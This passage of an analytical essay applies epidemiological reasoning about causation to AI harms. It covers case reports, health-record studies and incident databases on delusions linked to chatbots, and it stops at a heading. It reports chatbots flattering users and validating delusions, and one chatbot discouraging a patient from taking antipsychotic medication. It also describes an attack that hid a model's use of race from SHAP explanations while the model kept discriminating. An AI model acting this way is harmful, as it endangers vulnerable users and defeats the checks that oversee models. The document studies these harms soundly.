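Savitz (2021), in *Epidemiology and biological plausibility in assessing causality*, argues that a study's validity depends only on its methods. Physicists and engineers had said that the power-line studies must be wrong because they contradicted other sciences. Savitz, who had worked on one of those studies, replied that if the results were false, there had to be an error in the methods, such as in how subjects were chosen or exposure was measured. He still wanted biological evidence to count separately in the overall judgment.

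A calculation with invented numbers shows how far the two positions are compatible. Suppose that studies detect a real effect four times out of five, and report an effect one time in twenty when there is none. If laboratory work had already made the effect 50% likely, a positive study raises its probability to 94%. If repeated laboratory failures had reduced the probability to 1%, the same study raises it only to 14%. The study is equally good in both cases, as Savitz says, but in the second a reader should still doubt the effect, as Skrabanek would.

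Mayo and Spanos (2004), in *When Can Risk-Factor Epidemiology Provide Reliable Tests?*, separate two ways an association can mislead. It may not be genuine, or it may be genuine but have a different cause. Conflicting results, as with coffee, are a warning sign of the first problem, but the second can remain however many studies agree.

### Putting babies to sleep on their fronts

Sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) is the unexpected death of a baby that a full investigation cannot explain. For decades, doctors advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. The American paediatrician Benjamin Spock recommended this in his childcare manual from 1956 to 1985, according to *Gender-Affirming Treatment of Gender Dysphoria in Youth*. The main reason was that a baby on its back might choke on vomit. This mechanism was plausible, but *Sudden Infant Death Syndrome*, a 2021 review, reports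 no link between sleeping on the back and a higher risk of choking.

Evidence against the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts built up slowly. The Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position* (2026) describes a 1944 study in which 68% of the babies who died had been lying on their fronts. That figure meant little without a comparison to the share of healthy babies who slept that way.

Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005) later made the comparison in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, going through the studies in order of date. They found that by 1970 the evidence already put the odds of SIDS about 2.9 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs. For a rare event, that is close to a relative risk. The margin of error was wide, with a lower end of only 1.15, but turning a baby over takes parents almost no effort,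 so by Hill's standard this was enough to change the advice. Health authorities mostly waited until around 1990. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that a proper review in 1970 might have led to changes that prevented more than 10,000 deaths in Britain, and at least 50,000 across Europe, the United States and Australasia.

After American paediatricians changed their advice in 1992, the country's SIDS rate fell from 1.2 deaths per 1,000 births that year to 0.56 in 2001. *The changing concept of sudden infant death syndrome* (2005) warns that some of the later decrease may have come from recording similar deaths under other causes, in effect changing the case definition. Reclassification can't explain the whole pattern, because *Sudden infant death syndrome prevention* reports falling rates in the countries that adopted the advice. Nobody could ethically run a randomised trial, so these falls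 are the closest evidence to what Hill called "experiment".

Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *The fundamental need for unifying phenotypes in sudden unexpected pediatric deaths* describes research on serotonin, a chemical that helps a sleeping baby's brain respond to a build-up of carbon dioxide. Other researchers emphasise suffocation, and *Current SIDS research* suggests that sleeping face down may expose babies to toxins from bacteria in the bedding.

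Not knowing the mechanism limits what doctors can do about SIDS. According to *Altered 5-HT2A/C receptor binding in the medulla oblongata*, the American SIDS rate has levelled off despite continued publicity. Ding, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants*, report about 3,500 sleep-related infant deaths of all kinds in the country each year. Better compliance would help, since a fifth of mothers still do not put their babies on their backs to sleep, but doctors cannot treat the underlying vulnerability until they can identify it.

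### Hormones and heart disease

Observational studies were much less reliable for hormone replacement therapy. By the 1990s, several had found much less coronary heart disease among women who took hormones after the menopause, about 40% less in a large study of American nurses. There was also a plausible mechanism, because oestrogen lowers "bad" cholesterol and raises "good" cholesterol.

The Women's Health Initiative, an American trial, then randomly assigned 16,608 women to oestrogen plus progestin or to a placebo. The organisers stopped this part of the trial in 2002, after about five years, because the risks exceeded the benefits. There were 164 cases of coronary heart disease among the 8,506 women taking hormones and 122 among the 8,102 taking the placebo, a relative risk of about 1.3. A final count the next year lowered this to 1.24, and the remaining difference between the groups might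 have been due to chance. The trial found no sign of the expected protection, and strokes, blood clots and breast cancer were all more common among the women taking hormones.

Confounding was part of the problem, since women who chose hormones tended to be healthier and better off. Timing also mattered, because many of the nurses had started hormones near menopause, while women entered the trial at an average age of 63. The nurses' study also compared current users with non-users, so it could miss women who fell ill soon after starting and then stopped. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the nurses' records as if they came from a trial, following each woman from the time she started treatment. The relative risk over the whole period was 0.96, or almost no effect.

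The infant and hormone cases both count against relying on a plausible mechanism. Fear of choking supported a dangerous sleeping position, and improved cholesterol supported a treatment that did not protect the heart. Broadbent's distinction between showing how something *could* cause an effect and showing how it *does* applies here. The hormone studies also count against accepting a consistent association too readily. Changing the exposure and seeing what happened settled each question, as far as anything did.

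### From a population to one plaintiff

A court usually has to decide whether an exposure harmed one particular person. In American civil cases, the plaintiff must show that this is more likely than not. Some courts turn relative risk (RR) into a probability of causation:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

If exposure raises the number of cases from one to RR, the relative risk, then RR − 1 of those cases are extra. The extra cases make up more than half of the total when the relative risk is above 2. In 1995 a federal appeals court used this threshold to rule against families who blamed birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, because they could not show that the drug more than doubled the risk.

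In Hill's figures for British doctors, lung cancer killed 0.07 per 1,000 non-smokers a year and 0.57 per 1,000 of those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day. The relative risk is about 8.1, so the probability that smoking caused a light smoker's cancer is about 88%. For the teenagers with a relative risk of 1.2, the probability that the chatbot caused their depression is only 17%. All 504 depressed users would lose a lawsuit under the "more than double" rule, although the chatbot had caused depression in 84 of them.

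The result is only as accurate as the relative risk used to calculate it. Before the correction for loneliness, the teenagers' relative risk was 2.8, which would have given a probability of 64%, enough to win every case. An average can also hide people at much greater risk. If a product triples the risk for a few vulnerable people and doesn't affect anyone else, the overall relative risk may stay well below 2.

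The formula can give too low a probability when an exposure brings a harm forward. Suppose that 100 people in a group would have fallen ill this year anyway. The exposure makes them ill six months sooner, and also makes 50 people ill who would otherwise have stayed well until next year. The count goes from 100 to 150, so the formula gives a probability of one in three, even though the exposure harmed all 150. For this reason, the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have argued for decades that courts should not treat the formula's result as the true probability.

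Lawyers separate general causation, whether a product can cause this kind of harm, from specific causation, whether it harmed this plaintiff. Recent chatbot cases have mostly concerned specific causation. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of a mother's claims against Character.AI over her son's suicide to proceed. The judge had to decide only whether the allegations were plausible at that stage. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury weighed the evidence. In another case, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued OpenAI over his death. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that his misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm, and that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

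A Los Angeles jury decided a similar question about social media in March 2026, when it found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who had used their products since childhood. Meta had blamed her troubled family life. Under California law, the negligence had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a trivial contribution, but it did not have to be the only cause. The jury could therefore accept that her family life had also harmed her and still hold the companies liable. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, but those figures divide blame between the companies and do not estimate how much of her illness they caused. The verdict is also weak evidence about other users, since much of what the jury heard was specific to her life.

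### Model internals or outcome statistics

AI researchers have a similar dispute about mechanisms. Some emphasize understanding what happens inside a model. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in a 2025 essay that ignorance of how such powerful systems work was unacceptable, and hoped for something like a brain scan that would reveal most of a model's faults.

The best argument for looking for a mechanism is that it helps predict what will happen in new cases. Outcome statistics describe the models and situations that people have already encountered. Broadbent makes a similar point about painkillers, which is that doctors who know how a drug works can tell which differences between patients matter. An AI company can replace its model overnight, and without some idea of the mechanism, nobody knows whether last year's relative risk applies to the new one.

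Others would start with outcomes, as Parikh and colleagues do when they propose studying AI as an exposure. Tempest-Walters (2025), in *AI Epidemiology*, argues that current methods for examining models do not work well enough at scale. A single artificial neuron may respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. When researchers switch off one part of a model, other parts may compensate, so the part they switched off looks unimportant. One common method, SHAP, scores how much each input contributed to an answer, but in an experiment the paper cites, an attack cut the apparent importance of race by 90% while the model kept discriminating as before.

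Tempest-Walters proposes recording each recommendation an AI makes to a professional, rating its accuracy and its fit with official guidelines, and noting whether the professional overrides it. Over thousands of cases, the software would learn which kinds of recommendation experts tend to reject and would warn the next expert who received one. Tempest-Walters cites Hill as a precedent but calls timing and dose-response "essential criteria", whereas Hill said none of his viewpoints was essential.

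Despite the name, this system mainly measures errors in outputs. The first outcome it measures is whether an expert overrides the output. Tempest-Walters acknowledges that experts may share a bias and plans to check their decisions against what later happens to patients or borrowers, but has not yet done so. In the pilot, GPT-5 and one ophthalmologist assessed three eye cases and agreed on eight of the nine ratings. The paper reports this 89% as an intraclass correlation, a measure of consistency between raters, but it is just the share of ratings on which they agreed. In a separate chess demonstration, Tempest-Walters simulated the statistics about similar cases.

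The method could still help a hospital find bad recommendations quickly. It would miss most diffuse harms, because no expert is present to override the software when, for example, a teenager talks to a chatbot at night. The method could even hide a diffuse harm. If doctors gradually lose the skill or confidence to disagree with the software, they will override it less often and its reliability score will rise.

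Researchers need to study both the network and its users. Even a complete account of the network would not show how a lonely user reacts to it, and engineers could not work out what to change from a count of depressed users. It is sensible to follow Savitz's rule for biology here too, judging each kind of evidence by its own methods and then combining them.

### How much evidence is enough to act

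Governments have to decide what to do while this evidence is incomplete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt ineffective rules that are hard to remove, but people may suffer serious harm while governments wait for conclusive evidence.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding too much evidence leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks, because some harms are harder to measure than others and AI companies control much of the information about their products. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Casper and his colleagues therefore want the first rules to produce evidence, for instance by requiring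 companies to report incidents and document their systems.

Acting on weak evidence can also hurt people, and the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts is a terrible example. Hill's example of a nearly harmless precaution, restricting a drug for morning sickness, turned out to be less harmless than he thought. The maker of Bendectin, one such drug, withdrew it in 1983 because of lawsuits over birth defects, although later research did not show that it caused them. Hospital admissions for severe vomiting in pregnancy then rose, and American women had no approved drug for morning sickness until 2013. These harms are a much weaker argument against requiring companies to report what they know, since such a rule costs little and a government can repeal it.

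An expected-cost calculation makes the choice more precise. Suppose a million teenagers use a chatbot every day, and researchers think there is a 25% chance that it causes depression at the rate in the earlier example, which would mean 8,400 extra cases a year. At $10,000 per case, the total loss would be $84 million. Withdrawing the chatbot for a year would prevent all of these cases but cost users $30 million in lost benefits. Limiting its use at night would prevent half of them and cost $6 million.

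| Choice for one year | Cost if harmless | Cost if harmful | Expected cost at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $84 million | $21 million |
| Limit use at night | $6 million | $48 million | $16.5 million |
| Withdraw it | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million |

The night-time limit has the lowest expected loss, even though the chatbot is probably harmless. This holds for any probability of harm between about 14% and 57%. Below that range it is better to do nothing, and above it to withdraw the chatbot. These figures illustrate Hill's sliding scale, and the best choice does not change at the court's threshold of one half.

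The company could also apply the limit to a randomly chosen half of users. The first year's expected cost would then be $18.75 million, which is $2.25 million more than if it limited everyone. But if the chatbot is harmful, the limited half should have about 2,100 fewer cases than the other half, a far larger difference than chance would produce. Knowing whether the chatbot is harmful would save an expected $9 million in each later year, because the company could then either lift the limit or withdraw the chatbot.

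The 25% is the least certain number here, since experts looking at the same studies might reasonably say 5% or 50%. At 5%, the calculation favours doing nothing. The dollar figures also don't show that the harm falls mostly on the teenagers who become depressed, rather than on the company making the decision.

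## Case reports and health records: delusions linked to chatbots

Experts estimating the probability of a new harm often have little evidence beyond individual cases. People first noticed delusions linked to chatbots through such cases. A delusion is a false belief that a person holds regardless of the evidence against it. Delusions are a common sign of psychosis, in which someone loses touch with reality, and can also occur in mania, a period of extreme energy and elation with very little sleep. Journalists call the suspected harm "AI psychosis", but doctors have not adopted the term as a diagnosis.

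### From a conjecture to the clinic

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in an August 2023 editorial, nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, that realistic conversations with a system few users understand might feed delusions in people already prone to psychosis. He had no cases at the time. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* calls the idea a gut feeling and reports that chatbot users, and especially their relatives, have been writing to him ever since.

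The press began covering the subject in the spring and summer of 2025, with stories in *Rolling Stone*, *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues summarise five of the reported cases. In one, a 29-year-old mother with no psychiatric history asked ChatGPT for marriage advice and came to believe that a "guardian" from another plane of reality was her true partner. Dolan (2025) reports in *ChatGPT psychosis?* that monthly views of Østergaard's old editorial rose from about 100 to more than 1,300 in May and June 2025.

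Clinical reports came later. In late 2025, UCSF doctors published a case that the university's article *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes as probably the first in a peer-reviewed journal. By then, many doctors and patients had read the news stories, which made them more likely to connect an illness with a chatbot. Research on patients is still scarce. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) found 119 articles, but only seven dealt with AI psychosis, and six of those were conceptual.

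### Two patients

The patient in the UCSF case, called Ms A in *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), was a 26-year-old medical professional. She took an antidepressant and a stimulant for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but had never had psychosis or mania. After losing a lot of sleep while on call, she started using GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. She stayed up another night asking it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

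ChatGPT generated a warning that it could never replace him. It also listed his online traces and described "digital resurrection tools" that could help her build an AI that sounded like him. As she became more convinced, one reply read, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and certain that she could communicate with him.

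Her delusions cleared after doctors gave her antipsychotic drugs and stopped the stimulant, and she went home after a week. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She also went back to ChatGPT, which by then ran on GPT-5. She found it "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after sleeping little because of air travel, she had the same delusion about her brother and returned to hospital for three days.

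*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who did not use drugs and had no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis and gradually turned to it for advice about his personal life. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from the tariffs the United States imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT's replies consistently supported these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them.

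He went into a psychiatric ward voluntarily, though staff there gave him sedatives against his will. The mania and delusions faded after he left. Seven months later he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

### What a case report can show

Both reports show that heavy chatbot use came before the hospital admission. It may not have come before the illness, which starts before anyone diagnoses it. A person who is becoming manic sleeps less and talks more, and a chatbot is available at any hour. Eight weeks of increasingly intense use could therefore have been a cause of the young man's mania, an early symptom, or both.

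Chat logs are the most valuable part of these reports, since doctors rarely have a word-for-word record of how a delusion grew. In Ms A's log, ChatGPT encourages her and supplies new material, which the televisions and radios in older kinds of delusion could not do. Pierre said in Live Science's *A woman experienced delusions of communicating with her dead brother* that the idea of reaching her brother arose only during that night of chatting. But she raised the subject herself by asking about an AI version of him that she was "supposed to find", and the log does not record what she was thinking before she typed.

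Recovery is weaker evidence here than it would be for a drug rash. When doctors suspect a drug, they check whether the symptom clears after the patient stops taking it and returns if the patient takes it again. Ms A's history seems to follow that pattern, but resuming ChatGPT was not the only change before her relapse. She had also lost sleep, gone back on a stimulant and stopped her antipsychotic. Pierre and colleagues note that her second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from the chatbot, which suggests that its involvement may have been coincidental. The young man's recovery could be due to hospital care and sedatives, or to the episode ending on its own, as mania usually does.

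A case report can be stronger evidence for a narrower claim. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. They think the drugs were the more likely cause of the illness. But he refused an antipsychotic in the emergency department and gave the chatbot's advice as one of his reasons, and the transcript contains replies discouraging him from taking the medication. The doctors had both the advice and the patient's account of acting on it, so the case is fairly good evidence that a chatbot can interfere with treatment.

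Some published cases have even more possible explanations besides the chatbot. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl with delusions whose phone held three months of chatbot messages, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, total insomnia and fluctuating confusion, which can point to a physical illness.

No single case can show how often delusions linked to chatbots occur. Doctors publish reports on striking patients, not on people who talk to ChatGPT for weeks without becoming delusional.

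### How many users would fall ill anyway

Chatbots have so many users that coincidences are certain. Suppose that 100 million adults use them, and that 25 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots. The expected number of users who fall ill by coincidence is:

100,000,000 × 25 / 100,000 = 25,000 a year

That is about 480 people a week, and relatives of any of them could truthfully tell a reporter that the person had been using a chatbot.

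The rate of 25 is realistic and possibly low. A pooled estimate from studies published between 2002 and 2017 was 26.6 per 100,000 adults a year (margin of error 22.0 to 31.7). *Regional and sociodemographic variation of incident first-episode psychosis in Ontario, Canada* (2025) cites a rate of 33.3 in one area, excluding psychosis with mania or depression. In South London, the rate for all first episodes reached 77.5 at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic. Among 100 million users, these rates would produce between 22,000 and 77,500 coincidental cases a year.

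Most of those people would not have been talking to a chatbot for hours a day. If 1% of users do so, and their risk is otherwise average, 250 of them would fall ill by coincidence each year. If heavy use doubled their risk, there would be 250 extra cases, and the total among all users would rise from 25,000 to 25,250. No health service measures psychosis accurately enough to notice a rise of 1%, so a steady national rate would not show that chatbots are safe. To find the extra cases, researchers would have to compare heavy users with similar people who use chatbots lightly or not at all.

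Given the background rate of psychosis, Ms A might have become psychotic that week anyway, but the ChatGPT replies in her logs might still have made the episode worse.

### 185 self-reports

Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed reports submitted through the website of the Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates and reports with too little detail, they had 95 accounts from people who believed a chatbot had harmed them and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Pairs of raters with clinical experience read each account.

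The raters found delusions in 102 of the 185 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. More than half of all the reports described social isolation, a third described the breakdown of a relationship, and four described a death by suicide. The raters often disagreed about whether a short account described a delusion. Their agreement score was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

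Only 32% of the reports mentioned an earlier mental illness, probably in large part because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about it. Of those who wrote about themselves, 55% mentioned an earlier diagnosis, compared with 9% of those who wrote about someone else. The overall figure therefore doesn't show that chatbots mostly harm healthy people.

Everyone in this sample had sought out a place to report harm, so the percentages do not apply to chatbot users in general. Morrin and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their work as preliminary "signal detection", a search for early signs that deserve a proper study.

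### Patient records in Denmark and Tennessee

An advantage of health records is that the total number of patients is known. Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched more than ten million clinical notes, written between September 2022 and June 2025, on 53,974 psychiatric patients in central Denmark. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings they had generated with ChatGPT (Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*).

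The researchers found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of them read the notes independently and agreed that 38 patients had possibly come to harm. Eleven of the 38 had delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves, and five had eating disorders, which some had reinforced by using a chatbot to count calories. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, for instance to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

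The researchers could not tell what would have happened to the 38 without a chatbot, and wrote that the notes were not evidence of a causal effect. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, nevertheless classifies the study as a case in which chatbot use "directly led to" worse mental health.

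*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter case definition at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The researchers searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients from December 2022 to April 2026 for words related to AI, and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. That left 73 people. In 28 of them, the notes described chatbot use that had made the psychosis worse. Another 17 had used AI for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes, and 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

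The researchers then sorted the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened by the part the chatbot had played.

| Part played by the chatbot | Patients |
|---|---|
| Amplifier: validated distorted ideas and worsened existing symptoms | 18 |
| Object: became the subject of the delusion | 6 |
| Catalyst: set off new symptoms in someone previously healthy | 3 |
| Coauthor: developed a harmful story with the patient | 0 |
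| None of these | 1 |

Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 ordinary users. This does not show that chatbots make healthy people psychotic, because a first psychotic episode is not always a first illness. Twenty-five of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before, and 16 had already been in a psychiatric hospital. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable.

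How doctors take notes could also explain part of the difference. At a first episode, they want to know everything that changed in the patient's life, and a worried family may bring in the patient's phone. By a fifth admission, staff already have an explanation and may not ask about recent changes. The patients with worsened psychosis were also younger than those who only had delusions about AI (median age 27.5 versus 36.5), and first episodes are more common in young adults.

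### Two percentages that do not measure the same thing

The 28 patients are 0.013% of the people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt. Bergson and colleagues write that this "converges" with a figure from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% was about 560,000 people.

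| Source | What counts as a case | Period | Cases | Denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergson and colleagues | Diagnosed psychosis that chatbot use made worse, according to the notes | 40 months | 28 | 215,712 mental health patients | 0.013% |
| Danish record study | Any possible psychiatric harm from a chatbot, according to the notes | 33 months | 38 | 53,974 psychiatric patients | 0.07% |
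| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania in messages, whatever the cause | One week | About 560,000 | 800 million users | 0.07% |

Vanderbilt's 0.013% is about a fifth of OpenAI's 0.07%, but there is no reason to expect them to agree, because the first is a share of patients over more than three years and the second is a share of users in a single week. OpenAI's 0.01% is the closest match to Vanderbilt's figure, but it is a share of messages rather than people. The Danish share matches OpenAI's 0.07% almost exactly, though most of the 38 Danish patients did not have delusions. Some of these percentages are bound to look alike because they are all so small, even though their definitions differ.

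The Vanderbilt figure would also change greatly with another reasonable denominator. If 5% of the mental health patients had a psychotic disorder, 28 would be about 0.26% of them, twenty times the published share. The share would be higher still among psychotic patients who used chatbots, but nobody recorded how many did.

OpenAI's number could include many false alarms because, as the company itself explains, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones when a condition is very rare. As an invented example, suppose that 160,000 of the 800 million users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the company's software finds 90% of them, or 144,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else, that adds about 400,000 people. The total would be about 544,000, close to the published figure, and nearly three-quarters of them would be false alarms. OpenAI's software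 may be better than this or may miss more cases. Its figure also doesn't estimate harm, because it includes people who were already psychotic before they opened ChatGPT.

### Cases after GPT-4o

Bergson and colleagues recorded 24 of their 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. They noted that the model was known for sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them, but said their study could not establish causation. The dates alone are weak evidence. The study covered about 17 months before the release and 23 months after it, so 16 of the 28 cases would have fallen in the later period if they had been spread evenly. The monthly number of cases was about four and a half times as high after the release as before it.

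Growth in use could account for all of that. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in late 2023 and 800 million by October 2025. Doctors also became more likely to mention chatbots in their notes once the news stories appeared. A clinic with 100 affected patients every year would show the same rise in its records if staff found out about two of them in one year and nine in a later year.

The later period also includes about eight months after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's standard model. ChatGPT appears by name in the notes for only 15 of the 28 cases, and some of the others may have involved another company's chatbot.

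In most of the 86 self-reports that give a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. This timing fits the suspicion that GPT-4o contributed, since OpenAI admitted in April 2025 that an update had made the model excessively sycophantic and soon withdrew the update. But the dates may also cluster there because the support group opened its survey in August 2025, just after the first wave of press coverage, when people were most likely to remember and report recent harm.

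Tests of GPT-4o itself provide better evidence against it. For OpenAI, clinicians compared replies to difficult mental health conversations and found 39% fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations. These results make it plausible that GPT-4o was more dangerous for someone developing a delusion, but they do not show how many people it harmed.

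### When nobody asks

Doctors in the Danish service did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, so a case entered the records only if someone mentioned it and staff wrote it down. Notes on 126 of the 53,974 patients contained any of the search terms. Far more patients than that must have used a chatbot. If only a tenth did, the notes missed about 98% of users.

The true number of harmed patients is higher than 38, but nobody knows by how much. Multiplying 38 by 43 would probably overstate it, because staff are more likely to mention a chatbot in their notes when it features in a delusion than when it helps with a shopping list.

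Other people never reach the records that researchers search. In the Ontario area with 33.3 new cases of psychosis per 100,000 people a year, only 18.8 per 100,000 got into the specialist programmes for early psychosis. Vanderbilt's method also excluded anyone without a diagnosed psychotic disorder, so it would miss someone who spent months on a delusional project and recovered at home.

Even a patient who admits to using a chatbot may not reveal what was said in the conversations. *The Parallel Consultation* (2026) points out that the doctor is then missing clinical evidence, not just background. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* (2026) lists topics to cover, including why patients use AI, how attached they are to it and how it affects their daily lives. Asking about these takes a few minutes and would make the records more useful if doctors asked every patient, including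 those whose symptoms have nothing to do with technology. If a clinic asks about AI only when a patient has delusions, its records will link chatbot use to delusions whether or not the two are related.

### A public health emergency or a rare amplifier

Østergaard is the best-known advocate of the more alarming view. In Aarhus University's *New research*, he says the Danish cases are a small visible part of a larger problem and argues that it is too risky to let companies judge the safety of their own products. He accepts that growing awareness among staff explains part of the rise in cases and that a causal link is difficult to prove. But in an August 2026 report, he and Munkholm conclude that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions.

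Others share his sense of urgency. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, consider the causal claim unproven but want immediate action, including tests before release and monitoring afterwards of the kind regulators require for medicines. They quote a December 2025 letter in which American state attorneys general told AI companies that sycophantic and delusional AI was a danger to the public. According to an article in *Psychiatric Times* (2025), the companies neither watch carefully for harm nor report it openly.

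Karthik Sarma, a UCSF psychiatrist who helped write the report on Ms A, is more sceptical. UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, from autumn 2026, summarises his answer as "probably not". He has a patient with bipolar disorder who takes many showers when a manic episode is starting, and he suggests that heavy chatbot use may be a similar early sign. He thinks a chatbot might also worsen an episode, or bring it on sooner, in someone who would have had one anyway. He considers it unlikely but not impossible that a chatbot could trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability. The Vanderbilt results fit his view fairly well, since 18 of the 28 cases were amplifications and only three were in people the researchers classed as previously healthy.

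On present evidence, Sarma better explains how chatbots are involved. Transcripts show chatbots supporting and elaborating delusions, while the only evidence that they start psychosis in healthy people is a few cases like the young man's. His lack of any psychiatric history is weaker evidence than it seems, because tens of thousands of chatbot users have a first psychotic episode each year.

It is unclear how common the harm is, and the evidence for calling it "rare" is no stronger than the evidence for calling it an "emergency". The low percentages come from records that miss most chatbot use. Even a rare effect could harm many people, since about 900 million use ChatGPT every week. If chatbots seriously worsened a psychotic episode in one in 100,000 of those users each year, they would harm 9,000 people annually. Causing an illness to start earlier or making it worse is also a real injury,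 especially if the person loses a job or a marriage during the episode.

Some precautions make sense on either view. Østergaard advises caution for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and the hospital that treated Shah and Morrin's patient wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan while he was ill. A general ban on chatbots for psychiatric patients would be harder to justify, because almost as many of the Danish patients seemed to benefit from them as seemed to be harmed.

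Sarma's group is inviting psychiatric patients at UCSF to share their chatbot logs, which it will compare with their medical histories. Because the logs are timestamped, the researchers may be able to see whether a patient began writing all night before or after the replies started to endorse a delusion. They will still need logs from equally heavy users who stayed well.

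## Incident databases and reporting systems

Unlike hospital records, which cover only people who see a doctor, incident databases collect reports of every kind of harm from anyone. Some governments have also begun to require AI companies to report harms. These reports are useful for learning that a kind of harm exists, but they are a poor guide to whether it is becoming more common, because their number also depends on how many people use AI and how readily they report problems.

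### Two databases that start from the news

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to submit news articles and on human editors to decide whether each one describes an incident. The editors accept any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the database. Of the 5,866 submissions the editors had received, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, most of whom send in articles they happen to read. A harm that none of these contributors comes across is unlikely to appear in the database.

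The OECD's monitor, whose entry overstated what the Danish patient records showed, is mostly automatic. A news service groups articles about the same event, and a language model sorts the groups into incidents, hazards that could plausibly lead to incidents, and everything else. The monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards at the time of the same count. Some are duplicates, because the software processes news in four-day windows and can record a follow-up article published a week later as a second incident.

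Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to appear in either database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and tell somebody else. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit its definition. If half the cases that reached each filter got through, the database would contain one case in 64. A chatbot reply that shocks an American user may pass all six, because the user can post a picture of the reply. In their opposite example, a credit-scoring model penalises people in certain postcodes of a country where few people speak English. No applicant can see the pattern, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone notices the problem.

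### What a rising count means

The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

reports = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

Suppose that people use a system 100 million times in a year, that one use in 100,000 does harm, and that 2% of harms reach a database. That makes 1,000 harms and 20 reports. The next year, use triples, the rate of harm per use halves, and press coverage doubles the share of harms reported. That makes 1,500 harms and 60 reports. The number of reports has tripled, although the number of harms has risen by only half and each use is half as likely to do harm.

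People often read incident counts as measures of danger. In 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post stating that fraud with deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of real people, was "now a default business model". Four days later *The Guardian* reported that deepfake fraud was happening on an industrial scale and attributed this to a "study". In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite this as a warning, since the post was an informal commentary. Sean McGregor, who founded the database, is a co-author of the paper.

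### Press reports and compulsory reports of self-driving cars

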